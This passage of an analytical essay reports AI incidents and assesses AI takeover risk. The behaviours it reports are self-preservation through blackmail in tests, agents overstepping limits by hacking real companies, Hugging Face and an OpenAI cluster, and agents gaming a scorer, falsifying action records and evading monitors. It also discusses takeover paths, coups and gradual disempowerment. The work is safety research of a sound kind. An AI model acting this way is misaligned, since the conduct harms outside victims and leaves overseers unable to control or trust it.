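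Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs (a figure The Jerusalem Post also reports) and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The models behaved well when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, but the threat or the conflict alone was enough to make some of them misbehave.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario is contrived. The model had few less harmful ways to resist being shut down, and the affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a handful of emails, so a model trained on a lot of fiction could guess what was supposed to happen next. In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This makes it less likely that the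 model was just playing along, but the situation is still atypical.

The model seems to have acquired its aim of avoiding replacement in training. Anthropic now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the emails may have triggered a habit, much as finishing lunch can prompt a doctor to smoke even though she tells her patients to quit. The blackmail took a single message, and the model openly explained why it was doing it in its written reasoning. It didn't have to hold its aim for long or get past any obstacle.

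Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases very similar to the test also improved scores, but the models did no better on separate audits, so a good score on a well-known test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes subtler failures, in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human to act for them.

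Another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, shows more directly how training can produce an unwanted aim. An experimental model learned to cheat on real coding exercises that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. We would expect bad behaviour to spread this far beyond the exercises if the model had acquired an aim, but not if it were merely overzealous about a task.

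### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the mildest real incidents of that year. During tests and internal work, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the real-world impact was minimal.

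In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Haiku was overzealous in pursuing a very odd task, and its pursuit ended once it had sent the form. In other cases, Claude adapted by finding a way around a restriction when it should have stopped. Concealment is not among the four kinds of action Anthropic disclosed.

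The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were more serious. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases, and the company announced a fourth on 9 September. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours.

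The four models behaved quite differently:

- An early version of **Claude Opus 4.6**, in January, broke into outside systems after it had repeatedly tried to abandon the task, as SecurityWeek reports, and found no way to do so.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It realised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and it carried on in all four runs.
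- **An internal research model** stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so the good ending may have been luck.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

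Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and spent most of them trying to get the package published. When one approach failed, it tried another. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

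In a further experiment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The model continued largely because it had already started, and a fresh instruction was usually enough to stop it. An AI would need to be much more persistent than this to keep its aim for years against its makers' wishes, as Sable does.

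Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so all four cases fit overzealous pursuit. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question included a promise of privacy, and in 13 per cent otherwise. The model's reasoning would also have led one type of monitor to treat everything as simulated and miss the incident, so an AI can evidently mislead its overseers without planning to. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

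Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. It did so in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so a configuration error can't explain these runs.

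Models from other companies also seem to have carried test exercises into the real world. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system in testing before release (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies, and Google confirmed that this happened during tests.

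### The Hugging Face incident

The largest incident involved many agents at once, and its main outside victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People have compared the incident to a takeover scenario that Paul Christiano described.

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help.

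In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

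Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. But they had read the paper that introduced the test and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so days of hacking did not improve the agents' scores.

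The agents were very good at getting past obstacles. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board while repairing its systems, and agents in the new runs soon built another. By 12 July the agents had deep access to Hugging Face. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

They also kept projects going when individual agents stopped. The agent that started the board handed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The second agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the second agent. Some agents ended their own runs to gain information for the rest. Copies would behave this way if they cared about a result regardless of which copy achieved it.

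However, an agent loses little by making a sacrifice when it already expects to fail, as many of these did. One agent promised to give up its run, tried to delay for two hours, and gave in when another agent pressured it. Others ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped them when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

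Unlike Claude in the four break-ins, these agents tried to conceal what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications they found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was nearly always about fooling the scorer. It rarely and only weakly suggested that they wanted to deceive people. But no agent alerted a human. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous record. Because that model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them.

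"Overzealous pursuit of a task" is too generous a description of how the incident began. The agents were instructed to use one particular weakness in each program, and fooling a scorer was not part of the job. They were pursuing a pass mark, an aim they seem to have acquired in training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had been leaving each other such messages since May, long before the Hugging Face attack.

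It is less clear whether any of them sought lasting power. Most wanted access to Hugging Face as a means to something else, and when the company locked them out on 13 July, some just waited or posted an update for the others. But agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this episode because it fell outside the dates OpenAI had set for them, so outsiders know least about the agents' motives in the events that look most like a bid for power.

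### Persistence without a settled aim

Premise 3 is that the AI keeps the same goals over long periods and in unfamiliar conditions. The incidents contradict the view that AI agents are too erratic to carry out a long attack. Mythos 5 kept working on one plan through hundreds of setbacks, and OpenAI's agents kept up a joint campaign for days in systems that were new to them.

None of the cases shows an AI with a stable aim of its own that outlasts its task and resists correction. The pass mark comes closest, since agents chased it in many separate runs, but each agent wanted it only for the test it was taking. Their other aims changed easily, which is a serious weakness in a conspirator. Some agents drifted from their own tasks into helping the group, and the most active organiser lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful for its plans.

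The absence of such a case is only partly reassuring. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as those four. That is good evidence that blatant incidents were rare in its tests. But such a search mostly finds AIs that leave their actions and reasons in plain view, and an AI with a steady secret aim would have good reason to hide both.

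## Can inconsistent AI systems still seize power?

An AI with a consistent secret aim is the most likely to attempt a takeover, but an inconsistent AI may also be able to succeed. Some governments and armies have conquered large parts of the world even though their members forgot things, changed their minds and worked against each other. An inconsistent AI might do the same if it is so capable that its inconsistency hardly matters, if it fixes the inconsistency, if it gets a great many chances, or if it belongs to a group that is more consistent than any of its members.

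### Winning without being well organised

In November 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland with far more men, tanks and aircraft than the Finns had. The invasion was badly organized. Soviet columns got stuck on forest roads, where small groups of Finns on skis cut them off, and about five Soviet soldiers died for every Finnish one. Yet in March 1940 Finland had to give up about a tenth of its territory to make peace.

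Sohl-Dickstein measures a mind's effectiveness by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. By this measure, a mostly incoherent AI could still be more effective than the people resisting it if it were capable enough. If those people have a total capability of 100, in arbitrary units, and apply half of it coherently, their effectiveness is 50. An AI with a capability of 1,000 would match them by applying 5 per cent coherently, and one with a capability of 10,000 would need only 0.5 per cent.

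Sohl-Dickstein suspects that the coherent fraction falls as minds get smarter. Whether this would make a more capable AI less effective depends on how steeply the fraction falls. If C is capability and the fraction is proportional to C^(−a), effectiveness is proportional to C^(1−a), so extra capability reduces effectiveness only if a is above 1. In that case, a tenfold rise in capability cuts the coherent fraction by more than a factor of ten. Nobody has measured a. The people in Sohl-Dickstein's survey only gave rankings, which can suggest that the fraction falls but not how fast.

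However, the formula treats the incoherent part of a mind as idle, when it may be hindering the takeover. Suppose the AI with a capability of 1,000 puts 10 per cent of it into a takeover, while another 8 per cent goes into things that hinder the takeover, such as copies competing for the same computers or undoing each other's changes. The formula gives the AI an effectiveness of 100, twice that of the humans, but only 20 is left after subtracting the damage. In some tasks, extra work can't make up for failures at all. An AI that wastes half its work can still earn a fortune by working twice as much, but if one copy tells a human a secret, the other copies can't undo that by working harder.

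The Soviet army also had time to recover from failure. Its first offensive collapsed in December, and it spent January regrouping before it attacked again, because Finland was too weak to take advantage of the pause. An AI whose first offensive failed would also need time to regroup, and people could use that time to switch it off if they still controlled its computers. Raw ability is therefore a good answer to the objection if the AI has already escaped human control, but a much weaker one if it hasn't.

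### Repairing the inconsistency

An AI could also become more consistent by averaging several answers, which reduces random errors, or by having copies of itself vote. If five copies each make the right decision 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But if all five get the same tenth of decisions wrong, the majority will too, and adding more copies with the same flaw won't help.

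Dividing the work among agents also helps, because no agent then has to pursue a goal consistently for longer than it can. Companies already do this with people. An accountant who couldn't run an airline can still check its fuel bills, and the airline can keep operating after the accountant leaves.

OpenAI's agents tried both methods during the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents developed rules for their message board, with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, to avoid interfering with each other's work. Together they built modified versions of many of the programs they were supposed to break into. A single agent of similar ability probably could not have done this, even if it had run for a very long time. But the rules didn't always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied,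 and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

These methods are better at correcting mistakes than at resolving conflicting aims. A copy can check whether a stolen password works by trying it. Checking whether a plan serves the AI's aim requires knowing that aim, and copies with different aims will judge the same plan differently. A vote would decide which aim to pursue, but the copies that lost the vote would have little reason to work toward it.

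The most ambitious way for an AI to fix its inconsistency would be to design a more consistent successor. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says his main worry for the very short term is the automation of AI research. An AI that does this research would be well placed to remove its own weaknesses, and the company developing it would probably welcome the result, since customers also prefer an AI that doesn't lose track of its work.

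An AI with shifting aims would, however, have to decide which of them to give its successor. It might choose whichever aim was active at the time, and another copy might choose differently. The first AI might therefore not get what it wants, but a successor with stable, misaligned aims would be just as dangerous to people whether or not its predecessor intended those aims.

### A thousand chances

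Suppose an AI works in 1,000 separate deployments, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a serious attempt to gain power. If these chances are independent, the probability that no deployment tries is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the probability of at least one attempt is about 63 per cent.

Most attempts would presumably fail. If one in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a successful takeover would be about 1 per cent instead of 63. The deployments are also unlikely to be independent, because instances of one model have the same weights, and whatever leads one to make an attempt may well affect the others. This table divides the 1,000 deployments into groups whose members always act alike, and gives each group a 0.1 per cent chance of making an attempt:

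| How the deployments behave | Chance of at least one attempt | Deployments in an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 1 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 1% | 100 |
| All alike | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In every row of the table, an average of one deployment makes an attempt. Correlation makes attempts rarer but larger, so whether it lowers the risk of takeover depends on how much the chance of success grows with the size of the attempt. Suppose an attempt by one deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, while 1,000 acting together have an even chance. The risk of a successful takeover is then about 0.01 per cent if the deployments are independent and 0.05 per cent if they all act alike. The risk is five times as high when they all act alike, even though an attempt is over 600 times less likely. If a lone deployment had a 1 in 100 chance of success, the risk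 would be far higher with independent deployments.

OpenAI's agents acted very similarly. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, many had impossible tasks, and they were reading each other's messages, so they had much the same reasons to join.

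This makes a figure like 0.1 per cent hard to interpret. The model could have a tiny chance of misbehaving in any situation, or it could behave perfectly in almost every situation and very badly in a rare one. In the second case, a company could watch thousands of ordinary deployments without seeing anything wrong, and then see hundreds go wrong in one afternoon.

### Christiano's scenario

In November 2026 Paul Christiano described a takeover that begins with a group of this kind. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave his views as a private citizen. In the scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, agents working inside an AI company gain effective control of it and copy themselves to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies, by then far more capable than people, take over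 the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government.

Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, describes a similar path in more detail in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). A group of agents sets up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and weakens the security and monitoring that could expose it. The company keeps training more capable models, and the group recruits them. As staff hand over more and more work, the group gains control of the company and the development of its future AI. By then, governments and armies may depend entirely on these systems, which would let the group seize power by force.

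In an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thinks the risk of a takeover in that year is nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers go ahead at full speed. Because the 10 per cent figure allows for some slowing down and the one-in-three figure doesn't, we can't divide one by the other to work out how likely a superintelligence is to take over.

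A few days earlier, he had told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He changed his mind partly because of METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The odds are one researcher's judgement, and other well-informed people give very different ones. According to Patel, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at only about 20 per cent.

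This scenario requires less consistency from each agent than the older story about a single agent. Bostrom's AI has to hold the whole plan itself and then talk or hack its way out of confinement. Christiano's agents start inside the company, with access that the staff gave them for their work. No agent has to know the whole plan or last until the end. If one stops pursuing the plan, another can continue from its notes, and the company pays for the computers throughout. The agents can also start with fairly ordinary abilities, because the group gains most of its ability later, from the models the company goes on to build.

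So the group could be much more persistent than its members, but only if most of them, including the new models, kept the group's success as a goal.

### What would hold the group together?

In July 2026 the agents had an obvious reason to cooperate, since they all wanted to pass the same test and believed the same scorer stood in their way. That reason would have disappeared when the test ended. The group also depended on a few organisers. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of all the attack's known central coordinators, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not discover. The attack had also found nothing useful about the scorer, and activity fell sharply.

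A more lasting group might not need a common final aim. More computing power and less monitoring are useful for many purposes, so agents with different aims could cooperate to get them, just as revolutionaries with different goals can agree to remove a king. The alliance might collapse after it won, but by then people might have lost control of the company, and a fight between AIs would not necessarily restore it.

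This argument applies only to agents that want something beyond their current job. An agent that cares only about passing today's test has no reason to join a revolution that will take a year. Like Bostrom's human plotters, each ally would also have to wonder whether the others would turn on it later. Erratic agents might not think that far ahead, which would make them easier to recruit but also less reliable.

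The group would also have to make sure that each new model shared its interests, which is the same problem AI companies have. Patel reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. A group of AIs that used those approaches on its successors should expect similar odds, unless it found better approaches. But it would have an advantage over AI companies if it only wanted recruits that would help it get more computers and avoid monitoring. It could then tolerate a wide range of other aims, whereas people need a superintelligence to be much more trustworthy.

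Christiano's scenario requires both full escape and infiltration by insiders, and nobody has yet seen either happen. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classes both as hypothetical, though it counts breaking into and out of computer systems among the things AIs have already done. The agents that gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster in July came close to infiltration, but nobody has shown that they were trying to stay there in secret.

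Cotra considers the Hugging Face attack "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting from the simpler cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. The percentage is a judgement of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability of takeover. Cotra also expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation, which would be only the first step towards takeover. A reader suggested a simpler explanation of the attack, that the systems were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and deception useful. If so, another jump in ability might produce a far more impressive attack that still ended when the task did.

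### Warnings and resistance

An erratic AI is likely to try to seize power too early, and people learn from a failed attempt what to look for. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If every later attempt had the same chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 per cent. But if people learned enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the overall chance would stay below 2 per cent, however many attempts there were.

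The AIs would also be improving, and if new models doubled the chance of success as quickly as better defences halved it, the two would cancel out. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Fixing security flaws may take longer. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. By Constantin's account, he thinks fixing the companies' security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms in the meantime, but admits that few people agree.

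Cotra doubts that there will be another warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack. The agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on an automatic scorer, and Cotra thinks they could easily have focused on human investigators instead. This weakens the hope that failures will teach us enough. People learn only from the failures they notice, so the lessons may mostly concern careless AIs.

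People would also have to agree on what to do, and an AI could make that harder. In his lectures, Christiano said an AI might recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the AI down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing trouble or the government was abusing its power. In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, this would lower the fraction of human capability that is applied coherently. If that fraction fell from 50 per cent to 5 per cent in the earlier example, an AI with a capability of 1,000 could match the people by applying only 0.5 per cent of its own capability coherently.

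An AI agent has already tried such manipulation on a small scale. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software site, where human maintainers stood in its way. According to Christiano, as reported by Field, the agent created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. Deceiving a few volunteers about a piece of software is very far from dividing a country, but an erratic agent could do it in a short burst of effort, and many agents could do it at once.

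Force would be harder to obtain. In a debate with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, Erdil predicts that in 2027 AIs will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Robots like that could not defeat an army. Within the next year, a group of AIs would therefore need soldiers who obeyed it, weapons it could operate through computers, or a threat serious enough to make a government give in. Cotra's path avoids this problem by assuming that armies already depend on AI, but reaching that point could take longer than building the AI.

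Other AIs might also resist a takeover. If a thousand equally capable systems are guarding the world's computers, a single rogue system has little chance of seizing control, and making all of them more capable doesn't improve its odds. Rival companies and governments would have strong reasons to run such guards. But the guards have to behave differently from the systems they watch. If they are instances of the same model, whatever turned those systems against their operators may turn the guards too. Guards from several developers would be safer, provided the developers had not trained them in the same way or let one company's AI do most of the design.

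## What dangers remain if no AI tries to seize power?

If the objection is entirely right, no AI or group of AIs will ever keep an aim long enough to attempt a takeover. People could still lose control of their future if a would-be dictator or competition between countries supplied the steady purpose that the AI lacked. Competition could do this even if no country wanted the result. An AI with no steady purpose could also cause a disaster by accident.

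### Accidents

Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that AI failures would resemble industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues made the same forecast after finding that models' errors became more scattered the longer the models worked. In their example, an AI forgets about the nuclear power plant it is running. The AI does not direct the harm, and all the destructive power comes from the reactor. So the size of an accident depends less on how intelligent the AI is than on what people have connected it to. The AI that tried to report its vending machine's daily fee to the FBI was just as confused, but it could do little damage because it was only running a simulated business with $500.

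An accident also does more damage if many systems share the same flaw. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but the disruption lasted for days because staff had to repair many machines by hand. Thousands of instances of one AI model would likewise share its flaws.

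Failures can also set off other failures. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and lists "contagion effects" among their consequences. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to two failures on average, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. Connecting AI systems more closely could therefore make accidents much larger even if no individual system became less reliable.

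People can recover from most accidents because nothing is working against them as they clean up. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 left a large area closed to this day, but workers were able to seal the reactor. The exceptions are accidents that keep spreading or that people can't reverse, such as the release of an engineered virus from an automated laboratory, or a nuclear war that starts by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. An automated system that relied on the satellites would have passed the warning on. An accident of this kind could destroy civilisation, and so end human control for good, without any AI gaining from it.

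Most of the precautions are familiar from engineering. Companies can limit what any one system controls, use different software at different sites, and try out updates in a few places first. Independent checks are especially useful against random errors. If two inspectors each miss one error in a hundred, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in ten thousand. The inspectors would give much less protection against an AI like Sable, which would look for errors that both of them miss.

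### People who supply the aim

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. Nearly everyone who has tried to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and technicians who might refuse to help.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. They describe three ways it might happen. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with AIs that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company could keep its best models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack the government's systems and design weapons. Or someone could build a secret loyalty into AIs that the government later adopts.

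A secretly loyal AI would have to hide its loyalty through years of ordinary work, so that route is less likely if AIs are unreliable agents. Unreliability matters much less for the other two routes, because the plotters supply the aim and can repeat it whenever an AI drifts. Well-timed reminders like these usually stopped Mythos 5. The plotters could also replace an AI that became confused.

Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, but a request often doesn't reveal what the work is for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point about fraud in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because only the attacker sees how the steps fit together. Similarly, one AI might draw up guard rotas and another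 map a city's telephone exchanges, with nothing in either task to justify a refusal. Training would help more at the end, when somebody had to order armed machines to surround the parliament.

Replacing people with AI may also be harder than the plotters hope. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even an AI with general human-level intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a dictator will still need human officials. But a coup only has to replace the people whose refusal would stop it. In the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the refusal of a few elite units made a great difference.

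Past dictatorships have often ended when the ruler's own guards or generals turned on him. A ruler with obedient AI guards would have much less to fear from this, and might also use AI to find opponents before they could organise. A coup could therefore permanently deprive all but a few people of control. Those few might soon lose it too if the objection about agency were mostly but not entirely right. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, points out that plotters would have to trust their AIs with the seizure of power and could not easily use other people to control them. This would make it very easy for any AI that wanted power for itself to take it.

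The precautions against a coup partly conflict with those against a single rogue AI. Putting the most advanced AI in one heavily guarded project would make it easier to watch and harder to steal, but whoever ran the project would have the exclusive access that a coup requires. Davidson and his co-authors would rather have several independent parties share access and oversight. They also want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and governments to make sure military AI obeys the law rather than any one person.

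### Competition that nobody controls

"What failure looks like" (Christiano, 2019) describes a disaster that could happen without anyone plotting it and without an accident. (Another part of the essay covers AIs that seek influence, which the objection rules out.) AI is best at achieving goals that people can measure. A police force can count reported crimes much more easily than it can measure safety, so it might use AI to bring the count down. The AI might prevent some crimes, but it might also discourage victims from reporting others. Christiano expects such measures to improve at first along with the things people really want, then slowly diverge from them. By then, people may depend on AI to tell them how things are going, and it may be too late to change course.

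The people who choose the measures set the direction here, and competition keeps them from abandoning a measure that brings in money or votes. Hägele and colleagues worry similarly about badly chosen training goals.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole institutions. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well mainly because these institutions can't function without people. A government, their clearest example, needs people to pay taxes, fight in the army and run its offices. Even a totalitarian ruler needs human police, who come from the population they control and may refuse an order. This dependence gives governments a reason to educate people, keep them reasonably content and sometimes let them vote.

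Suppose AI gradually takes over this work. Each step makes sense, because AI officials are cheaper and faster, and a country that insists on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. But each step also makes citizens easier to ignore. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. If the government taxed all income at the same rate and half the workforce went on strike, it would lose at least 30 per cent of its revenue. If AI cut the workers' share to 4 per cent, the same strike might cost the government only 2 per cent. AI surveillance could also help the government stop protests before they became large enough to matter.

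Some governments depend very little on taxing their citizens because they live on income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states" as evidence that a government pays less attention to its people when it doesn't need their money. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government needs less of its citizens' money, though Norway's government still needs human soldiers, judges and clerks.

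The most obvious remedy is to tax the AI companies and pay everybody an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could make matters worse, since citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. They also argue that making each AI do what its user wants wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that assesses taxes exactly as the ministry asked still makes the ministry less dependent on people.

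Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this account includes feedback loops that reinforce the loss of control but leaves out any that slow it down. As a result, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Past technologies have met a great deal of opposition. Italy and Germany, for example, closed all their nuclear power stations after long public campaigns. Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so a major conflict over AI could begin before AI has replaced most workers, though he doesn't promise that it would end well.

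Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This is a plausible reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to expect it to fail. Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the early stages, when people can still strike, vote and refuse to enlist, and much weaker once governments no longer need workers or soldiers. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people resist soon enough.

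If people don't keep control of their institutions, the loss could be permanent. Brutal or badly run states have often collapsed because they still needed people to run them, and a state run by AI might not. A gradual loss would give people more time to respond than a hard takeoff would, but there would be no single machine to switch off, and switching off all the AIs might stop the food supply. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose precautions that have little to do with catching a rogue AI. These include tracking how much of the economy and how many major corporate decisions people have handed over to AI, and strengthening human control over institutions while people still have the power to insist on it.

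### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will cause serious problems, but that societies can deal with them much as they have dealt with problems from earlier technologies. They call AI a "normal" technology, but compare its importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

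Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a new ability takes a long time to change the world. Somebody has to turn it into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators have to approve its use in places like hospitals. People would also test an AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept a version of the objection about agency. They expect an AI trained to maximise one objective over a long period would be "more ineffective" than dangerous in the real world.

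Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to guard against accidents where carelessness costs them money, and think regulation can supply that incentive where the market doesn't. Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and did better than its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence. In older industries such as steamboats and meatpacking, competition made companies careless until regulation forced them to pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

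The incidents of 2026 expose a weakness in the argument that an AI must earn access to important systems. Nobody gave Mythos 5 or OpenAI's agents the access they took during their tests. But Hugging Face locked the agents out, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

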